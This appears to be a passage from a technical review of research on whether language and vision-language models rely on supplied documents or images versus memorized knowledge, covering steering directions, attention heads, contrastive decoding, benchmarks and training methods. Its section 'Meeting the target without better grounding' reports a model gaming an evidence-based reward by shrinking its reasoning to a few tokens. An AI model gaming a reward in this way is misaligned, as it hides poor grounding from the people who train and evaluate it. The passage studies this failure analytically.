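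The finding also seems to conflict with the view that hallucinations come from relying too much on memory. The two may be compatible, since a model can follow the passage when it contains a clear answer and fall back on memory in longer responses when the passage has no clear answer.

### A direction that switches between context and memory

Minder, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Controllable Context Sensitivity and the Knob Behind It*, looked for a single internal state that determines whether a model follows its context or its own knowledge. They gave a model a false statement, such as that Paris is in England, asked where Paris is, and told it which of the two to follow. The right answer is "England" when the model is told to follow the context and "France" when it is told to use its own knowledge, so a model that always follows the same source can't do well. After fine-tuning on this task,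 versions of Llama-3.1, Mistral-v0.3 and Gemma-2 were 85–95% accurate.

In each of these models, they found one direction in one layer that worked as a switch. If $u$ is a vector of length 1 in that direction, setting the state's value along it to $c$ gives

$$h'=h+(c-u^{\top}h)\,u$$

and leaves everything perpendicular to $u$ unchanged. One value of $c$ makes the model follow the context, and another makes it answer from memory. The direction they found in a fine-tuned model also worked in the ordinary chat version and the base version of the same model, neither of which had trained on the task. So fine-tuning probably didn't create the mechanism. Each model family needed its own direction, however, as one would expect when separately trained networks arrange their vectors differently.

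Changing this single number changes which of two known answers the model gives, which is stronger evidence of cause than a correlation with labels. But it doesn't show that the number can be used as is to measure grounding. The task gave explicit instructions, and the direction might mainly represent what the user asked for. Instructions had the largest effect in Jeripity Venkata's tests, so a direction that represents them could strongly affect the answer without showing what the model does when the user states no preference. A tester would also need to show that the number identifies the source when both sources give the same answer, which can't be tested with conflicting sources.

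### Heads that change roles

Other researchers have looked for the same choice in attention heads. They call a head a *context head* if it promotes the document's answer and a *memory head* if it promotes the remembered one. Such heads would make measurement simple, because a tester could find them once and then monitor their activity in any answer.

*Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models* (Li, Chen and Tong, 2025) found that influential attention heads could contribute to both the document's answer and the one from the model's memory at once, and that half of the leading context heads reversed their role when the conflicting text was coherent. The heads' roles therefore depend on the kind of document as well as on the model.

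A context score based on a fixed list of heads could therefore mislead. A tester might choose the heads using passages with one name swapped, then apply the score to well-written documents in which half of those heads make the document's answer less likely. High activity in those heads would then look like use of the document. To rely on the score, the tester would have to repeat the intervention on documents of the kind being scored and confirm that silencing the chosen heads still makes the document's answer less likely.

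## Decoding and training that raise dependence

If dependence is a good measure of grounding, a model that depends more on its context should write fewer unsupported statements. Researchers can raise dependence by steering a model along an internal direction, changing how the software picks each token, or training the model differently. Their results also show what gets worse when dependence increases.

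### Context-aware decoding

*Context-aware decoding* runs the model twice for every token, with and without the context, and favours the tokens that the context made more likely. Shi, Han and colleagues (2023), in *Trusting Your Evidence*, start from a token's probability with the context and multiply it by a power of the ratio between the two runs:

$$\tilde p(y_t)\propto p(y_t\mid x,c,y_{<t})\left(\frac{p(y_t\mid x,c,y_{<t})}{p(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}\right)^{\alpha}$$

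The logarithm of the ratio is the token's PMI, and $\alpha$ sets how much it counts. In logarithms, the right-hand side is $(1+\alpha)$ times the log-probability with the context, minus $\alpha$ times the log-probability without it. A model computes its log-probabilities from raw scores called logits, which differ from them only by a constant shared by every token. That constant disappears when the softmax function turns the scores back into probabilities that add up to 1, so the rule becomes

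$$\tilde p(y_t)=\mathrm{softmax}\bigl[(1+\alpha)\,\mathrm{logit}(y_t\mid x,c,y_{<t})-\alpha\,\mathrm{logit}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})\bigr]$$

With $\alpha=0$ this is ordinary decoding.

When the passage places the Eiffel Tower in Rome, "Rome" has a probability of 0.70 with the passage and 0.02 without it. With $\alpha=0.5$, its new weight is $0.70^{1.5}/0.02^{0.5}$, or 4.14. The weight of "Paris" is $0.25^{1.5}/0.90^{0.5}$, or 0.13, and the remaining answers, treated as one token, get 0.04. Dividing by the total of 4.31 gives probabilities of 0.96 for "Rome", 0.03 for "Paris" and 0.01 for the rest. With the passage that names Paris, the same rule raises "Paris" only from 0.98 to 0.99.

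Shi and colleagues point out that the rule changes nothing if the context has no effect on the probabilities. But irrelevant text usually has some effect, and the rule amplifies it whether or not the context supports the answer. Suppose a passage about hotels in Rome doesn't mention the tower, but raises "Rome" from 0.02 to 0.12 and lowers "Paris" from 0.90 to 0.80. With $\alpha=0.5$, the rule raises "Rome" further, to 0.26. With $\alpha=1$, "Rome" reaches 0.48 and overtakes "Paris" at 0.47.

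The 2023 tests did not include irrelevant documents. They used $\alpha=1$ for questions and $\alpha=0.5$ for summaries. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for two of the eight models. NQ pairs each real search question with a document that answers it, and NQ-Swap is a version of NQ made by entity substitution. In MemoTrap, the model is asked to give a proverb an unusual ending, such as completing "Better late than" with "early".

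| Model | Decoding | NQ | NQ-Swap | MemoTrap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-30B | Ordinary | 23.8 | 9.6 | 25.8 |
| LLaMA-30B | Context-aware | 34.0 | 37.7 | 50.6 |
| FLAN-T5 11B | Ordinary | 85.5 | 73.0 | 82.0 |
| FLAN-T5 11B | Context-aware | 82.5 | 77.1 | 88.7 |

LLaMA-30B had not been trained to follow instructions, and it missed three quarters of the ordinary questions even when given the right document, so it had a lot of room to improve. FLAN-T5 had been trained to follow instructions, and its training included NQ. It gained much less from the method and lost 3 points on the unedited documents, probably because the rule penalises any token the model would have produced without the document, including correct answers it has memorised. Current models are closer to FLAN-T5 in this respect.

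Context-aware decoding improved automatic measures of factual consistency for all eight models on both news datasets, which suggests that its summaries contained fewer unsupported statements. In one example, the summary from ordinary decoding gave a dead actor's age as 82, which the article didn't mention. The summary from context-aware decoding left out the age and named two of his television series, both from the article.

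A later test on Llama 3.1 8B gave smaller and less consistent gains. When He, Yen and colleagues (2025), in *Precise Information Control in Long-Form Text Generation*, applied the method to ambiguous questions with retrieved passages, the share of expected answers that the model included rose from 52.5% to 56.2%. On another task, where the model had to name people born in a given place using statements that a larger model had already checked, the share of accurate claims went from 65.9% to 63.6%, a difference well within the margin of error.

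### A contrast that grows with the answer

M3ID, the decoding rule from *Multi-Modal Hallucination Control by Visual Information Grounding*, applies the same contrast to images and strengthens it as the caption gets longer. It is meant to counter the fading of the image's influence. Let $\ell_c$ and $\ell_u$ be a token's log-probabilities with and without the image. The method assumes that $\ell_c$ is a mixture of $\ell_u$ and the log-probability $\ell^*$ from an imaginary model that never forgets the image:

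$$\ell_c=\gamma_t\,\ell^*+(1-\gamma_t)\,\ell_u,\qquad \gamma_t=e^{-\lambda t}$$

Here $t$ is the token's position and $\lambda$ is the assumed rate of forgetting. Solving for $\ell^*$ gives

$$\ell^*=\ell_c+\frac{1-\gamma_t}{\gamma_t}\,(\ell_c-\ell_u)$$

M3ID is context-aware decoding with a weight $\alpha=e^{\lambda t}-1$ that grows with the token's position $t$. For $\lambda=0.02$, the weight is 0.22 at the 10th token, 1.72 at the 50th and 6.39 at the 100th. M3ID skips the correction when the model gives one next token a high probability, so that it doesn't penalise an obvious word such as "butter" after "peanut".

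The share of mentioned objects that weren't in the picture fell from 8.1% to 5.9% for the 7-billion-parameter LLaVA model, and from 7.4% to 5.5% for the 13-billion-parameter one. A model can lower this share by writing shorter captions that name fewer objects, so Favero and colleagues also measured coverage, the percentage of the annotated objects that the captions mention. Coverage rose from 53.3% to 55.1% for the smaller model and fell from 55.2% to 54.0% for the larger one, which suggests that most of the improvement did not come from shorter captions.

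The next table comes from a separate run with the smaller model and shows what happens as $\lambda$ increases.

| $\lambda$ | Invented objects (%) | Coverage (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary decoding | 8.0 | 53.5 |
| 0.001 | 7.3 | 53.7 |
| 0.02 | 5.8 | 55.0 |
| 0.03 | 6.2 | 52.0 |
| 0.1 | 7.2 | 45.5 |

With $\lambda=0.1$, the output depends on the image more than in any other row, yet most of the reduction in invented objects is gone and coverage is 8 points below ordinary decoding. This result is a counterexample to treating more dependence as better grounding. Favero and colleagues call the problem overcompensation. If a picture shows a man walking a dog on a lead, the word "dog" already makes "man" likely, so the rule may suppress "man" even though the man is visible. Prefix leakage makes the problem worse, because M3ID treats all of the fading as forgetting.

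M3ID also improved accuracy on yes-or-no questions about whether an object is present, from 63.8% to 77.5% for the larger model. It also cut that model's rate of "yes" answers from 83.7% to 61.8%. Subtracting the scores from a run without the image can correct a general preference for "yes", so some of the accuracy gain may have come from a better threshold between the two answers instead of more information from the picture.

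### Relevant and irrelevant documents

The hotel passage shows why such methods need testing on documents that don't contain the answer. *CUB* does this for seven techniques. It doesn't test the 2023 method, but it includes two related contrastive decoding rules. COIECD intervenes mainly where it finds signs of a knowledge conflict, while ACD weights the runs with and without the context by how uncertain each one is. Another technique switches off memory heads, and a fourth switches off context heads. The remaining three are fine-tuning, better prompts, and a multi-agent setup in which copies of the model separately check whether the document is relevant and whether the answer follows it.

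The benchmark covers eleven models: GPT-2 XL, Pythia 6.9B, six versions of Qwen 2.5, Command A, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini. Some techniques need access to a model's internals, so not every technique was tested on every model. The questions come from NQ, the fact-checking dataset DRUID, and CounterFact, whose contexts are single artificial sentences.

When the document is relevant, a model scores a point for giving the answer the document supports, even if that answer is false. When the document is irrelevant, the model scores a point for giving the same answer it gave without context. The first score is a reasonable test of dependence. The second measures resistance to distraction, which is useful but isn't grounding, since an irrelevant document can't support the remembered answer. On NQ, a model that abstained because the document didn't help would normally lose the point.

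On NQ and DRUID, every technique had an average net gain close to zero across all documents. Switching off memory heads made models follow conflicting documents more often, but also made irrelevant documents much more distracting. ACD had the opposite effect. The table lists the combinations on NQ that no other combination beat on one score without doing worse on the other.

| Model and technique | Follows relevant documents (%) | Keeps its answer despite irrelevant ones (%) |
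|---|---|---|
| Qwen 32B, fine-tuned | 74.2 | 46.3 |
| Qwen 32B chat version, ACD | 67.7 | 57.4 |
| Qwen 32B, ACD | 65.9 | 57.6 |
| Qwen 7B chat version, multi-agent | 59.1 | 73.3 |

The irrelevant passages in NQ were difficult, chosen from the same Wikipedia page as the answer for their similarity to the question. DRUID is a much weaker test of distraction, because only 0.4% of its 4,302 test items, or about 17, have irrelevant documents. The 94.12% reported for one technique on those items is therefore 16 out of 17.

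Prompting, fine-tuning and switching off memory heads brought every model close to a perfect score on CounterFact's artificial conflicting sentences, but none of the three improved scores nearly as much on NQ or DRUID. Testing only on CounterFact would therefore overstate how well these techniques work. Better prompts gave the steadiest results across different kinds of document and are also the easiest to apply. Fine-tuning was worthwhile on NQ, where it brought Qwen 7B up to the level of the ordinary 32B model.

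### Training with and without documents

Including documents in a model's training examples also affects how much the model later relies on documents it is given. Lee, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *Instruction Tuning with and without Context*, fine-tuned two copies each of Llama 2 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B on about 29,000 instructions with model responses. One copy of each model saw a relevant passage before the sentences of the response that used it, and the other saw only the instruction and the response. Training rewarded both copies for predicting the response, not the passage.

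When documents were available at test time, the copies trained with passages scored 5.5 points higher on average across eleven datasets. The largest gains were on a version of NQ with altered answers, where Llama 2's score rose from 54.1% to 75.1%. But Llama 2's score fell from 69.8% to 60.2% on another dataset of short factual questions, and Qwen's fell by almost 6 points on HotpotQA.

Internal measurements also indicate that the models trained with passages used them more. In the Llama 3.1 copy trained with passages, the passage received more attention than any other part of the input for 60.6% of generated tokens, compared with 23.6% in the copy trained without them. Lee and colleagues also compared each copy's internal vectors with and without a document. The average cosine similarity was 0.55 for the copy trained with passages and 0.83 for the other, so adding a document changed the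 first copy's processing more.

Training with passages also lowered accuracy when the model had no documents. Lee and colleagues suggest that a model is less likely to store a fact in its weights when the passage supplies it during training. To test this, they trained copies of the model on false facts that contradicted what it had already learned. The copy trained without passages memorized more of the false facts and forgot more of the true ones than the copy trained with passages. The lower accuracy may therefore come from learning fewer new facts during fine-tuning, not from erasing old ones.

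The effect also carried over to images. When Lee and colleagues turned the text models into image models using the same procedure, those trained with passages invented fewer objects in one captioning test. For the Llama 2 pair, 7.3% of the objects mentioned were invented, compared with 9.3% without passage training. Facts that came late in a caption were also more accurate. These results are better evidence for grounding than the attention figures, because nobody had trained the models specifically to attend more to the pictures.

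A developer who needs both abilities could mix the two kinds of example. An even mix gave the best balance for a single model, with an average score of 55.6 over nine datasets. Using two models, one for questions that came with a document and one for questions that didn't, scored 56.7. That gain is small given the extra work of running two models, and the method assumes that any document supplied is worth using. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that their study assumes reliable and relevant contexts, where greater dependence does the least harm.

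### Removing names from the training text

In *Knowledgeless Language Models*, Cohen, Lechtenbörger and colleagues (2026) try to prevent a model from storing facts. Before training, a program replaces the names of people, places and organisations with placeholders such as "PERSON184". A name keeps the same placeholder throughout a document but gets a new one in the next, so the model can learn how sentences about people work without learning anything about a particular person. Numbers and dates stay in the text, and the program misses about 10–13% of names.

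They trained pairs of small models (135 million to 3 billion parameters) from scratch, one on the original text and the other on the anonymized text. They then fine-tuned each model on each benchmark. At test time, the program also anonymizes the question and any documents, then puts the real names back into the answer.

The models lost almost all their ability to answer without documents. On LAMA, a test of factual recall, the 3-billion-parameter model scored 3.8% without documents, compared with 40.3% for its ordinary counterpart. With documents, it scored 49.8%, slightly above the ordinary model's 46.8%. The next results are for a pair of 1.7-billion-parameter models that answered from passages found by keyword search.

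| Dataset | Ordinary model | Model trained on anonymized text |
|---|---|---|
| NQ | 35.7 | 44.9 |
| TriviaQA | 52.8 | 63.4 |
| FEVER (fact-checking) | 79.6 | 84.2 |

The first two gains are relative improvements of 20–26%, while the third is about 6%. The anonymized models also abstained more often, on 19% of NQ questions compared with 11%. Here, less reliance on memory came with fewer unsupported answers. When the models could decide whether to search, the rate of unsupported answers on NQ fell from 21.5% to 13.2%.

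The models' confidence also became more informative. *Expected calibration error* is the average gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy, after grouping answers of similar confidence. If a model gives a group of answers a probability of 0.8 and 70% of them are right, that group has a gap of 0.1. For the models trained on the most text, 20 billion tokens, the error fell from 0.104 without anonymization to 0.076 with it. The probability that a correct answer received more confidence than a wrong one rose from 0.768 to 0.806.

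Some of this may come from the anonymized input rather than the absence of stored knowledge. No one can answer a question such as "Where was PERSON1 born?" from memory, so the test itself partly causes the closed-book collapse. Placeholders may also make reading easier, since the model can copy a single token instead of a long, unfamiliar name. Cohen and colleagues did try other ways of disturbing the training text, such as masking random tokens or shuffling names, but these helped only marginally. The models are also very small by current standards.

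The method makes the two passages about the Eiffel Tower identical, something like "BUILDING1 is in CITY1". The model answers "CITY1" both times, and the program turns it into "Paris" or "Rome". The answer depends completely on the passage, but the model cannot detect that one of the passages is wrong.

### Rewarding the right part of an image

A reward for depending on the image as a whole doesn't distinguish relevant details from distractions. *Evidence-RL* (2026) tries to reward dependence on the relevant part. The model produces 32 answers to each question about an image, and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely.

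To score an answer $y$, the method replaces the internal vectors for one region of the image with the average of their neighbours. For image $I$, question $q$ and region $\Omega$, the fall in the answer's log-probability is

$$s(\Omega)=\log p(y\mid I,q)-\log p(y\mid I_{\setminus\Omega},q)$$

This is a leave-one-out score for a piece of the picture. The method calculates it for a region that should contain the evidence and for three other regions of the same size. The evidence margin compares them:

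$$m=\tanh\left(\frac{s(\Omega^{\mathrm{ev}})-\mu}{\sigma+\epsilon}\right)$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the three other scores and $\epsilon$ is a small constant. If masking anything disturbs the model equally, $m$ is near zero. The reward combines the margin with a score $R_{\mathrm{ans}}$ for correctness:

$$R=R_{\mathrm{ans}}\cdot\tfrac12\bigl(1+\tanh(m/0.2)\bigr)+0.1\,m$$

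A correct answer with no margin gets half the credit for correctness, and one with a large positive margin gets nearly all of it. In one example, two attempts correctly counted four wheels on a car, so a reward for correctness alone would have been the same for both. The attempt based on the assumption that a saloon has two wheels at the front and two at the back received a reward of 0.11. The attempt based on one front wheel, two rear wheels and a spare identified in the picture received 0.78.

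The average score of Qwen2.5-VL-7B over nine benchmarks rose from 61.2 to 67.1. The most relevant gain is on FREAK, whose images show things that contradict ordinary expectations, such as a rolling pin with one handle. Accuracy there rose from 12.2% to 26.4%, though the model still failed on most of the questions. Since the usual answer is wrong, the model is unlikely to have improved by guessing better from the text.

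*Evidence-RL* also compared rewards on a newer model, Qwen3.5-9B, with the same data and amount of training. The untrained model averaged 62.5. Rewarding only correctness gave 61.2, and adding the evidence margin gave 73.8. The benefit of the margin varied by test. On one perception test, rewarding only correctness raised the score from 46.4 to 72.9, and the full reward gave only 73.1. On HallusionBench, which tests for visual hallucinations, correctness alone gave 57.9 and the full reward gave 78.1.

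PAPO, an earlier method that rewards dependence on the whole image, averaged only 41.1 in this comparison. The model fell into repetitive reasoning and hit its 24,000-token limit on 58% of attempts. A model trained with PAPO elsewhere scored reasonably well, so whole-image rewards don't always fail. But a model can become much more sensitive to its input while getting worse at answering.

The evidence margin is a noisy signal. The regions come from existing object boxes that nobody chose to suit the question. On counting questions, masking the supposed evidence lowered the answer's probability more than masking other regions in only 63.4% of cases, compared with 50% by chance. With a blank image the figure was 40.4%, and replacing the box with one around a random object reduced the average margin from 0.268 to 0.015. So the margin responds to relevant content, but it will often reward or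 penalise the wrong attempt.

The trained model also got some questions wrong that the original model had answered correctly. Some science questions come with a blank placeholder image. In one, the choices for the weight of a cement truck are 20 tons, 20 pounds and 20 ounces. The original model chose 20 tons. The trained model replied that it couldn't tell from the image, which the benchmark marked wrong. That reply is right for a user who wants only what the image shows, but other users would find it irritating.

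### Meeting the target without better grounding

A model can also learn to optimize the measure itself. When *Evidence-RL* averaged the margin over the written reasoning instead of scoring only the final answer, the model got more reward by dropping words that didn't depend on the evidence. On counting questions, its reasoning shrank to an average of 3.6 tokens, little more than the names of objects. It got higher training rewards than the standard version but gained slightly less on the benchmarks on average (10.6 points against 11.3).

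The likelihood gap would be even easier to raise, because a model can do it by giving the answer a lower probability when the context is absent. Rewarding the gap alone could also favour a misreading, such as mistaking the date of a staff meeting in the warehouse memo for the closing date. *Evidence-RL* rules out this mistake in training by requiring a correct answer, but this works only where someone has supplied one.

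He and colleagues train for support instead. They give a model a list of short statements and ask for a text that contains only what is on the list. They delete some statements at random and have the model write a second text from the shorter list. Some training examples teach the model to prefer the original text when given the full list, and others teach it to prefer the second text when given the shorter list. The second kind teaches it to leave out a fact that the list no longer supports, even if the text reads well with that fact included.

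Their model started from Llama 3.1 8B, which they had also used to test context-aware decoding. It included 61.5% of the expected answers to the ambiguous questions, compared with 56.2% for context-aware decoding, and 86.0% of its claims about birthplaces were accurate, compared with 63.6%. Their model had also been trained on similar writing tasks, so the comparison doesn't isolate the choice of target. Still, the results suggest that amplifying a model's dependence on its prompt is a weak substitute for teaching it what counts as support.

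A text can get full marks for support by copying out the list. To check for this, He and colleagues had a separate judge rate how well each text followed its instructions. The copied lists averaged 2.01 out of 5. Their model averaged 3.92, slightly above the original Llama's 3.75, so it had not simply learned to copy.

However, the trained model had become much more willing to repeat falsehoods. One set of tasks swaps the subjects of biographies, so the model must, for example, describe Oscar Wilde as a discoverer of quantum mechanics. The original Llama scored 23.7 out of 100 for including all the supplied statements and no others, and the trained model scored 81.0. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 1.0 because it consistently refused to write falsehoods. The benchmark ranks it last, which is fair if the user wanted fiction but penalizes the better response if they wanted a biography.
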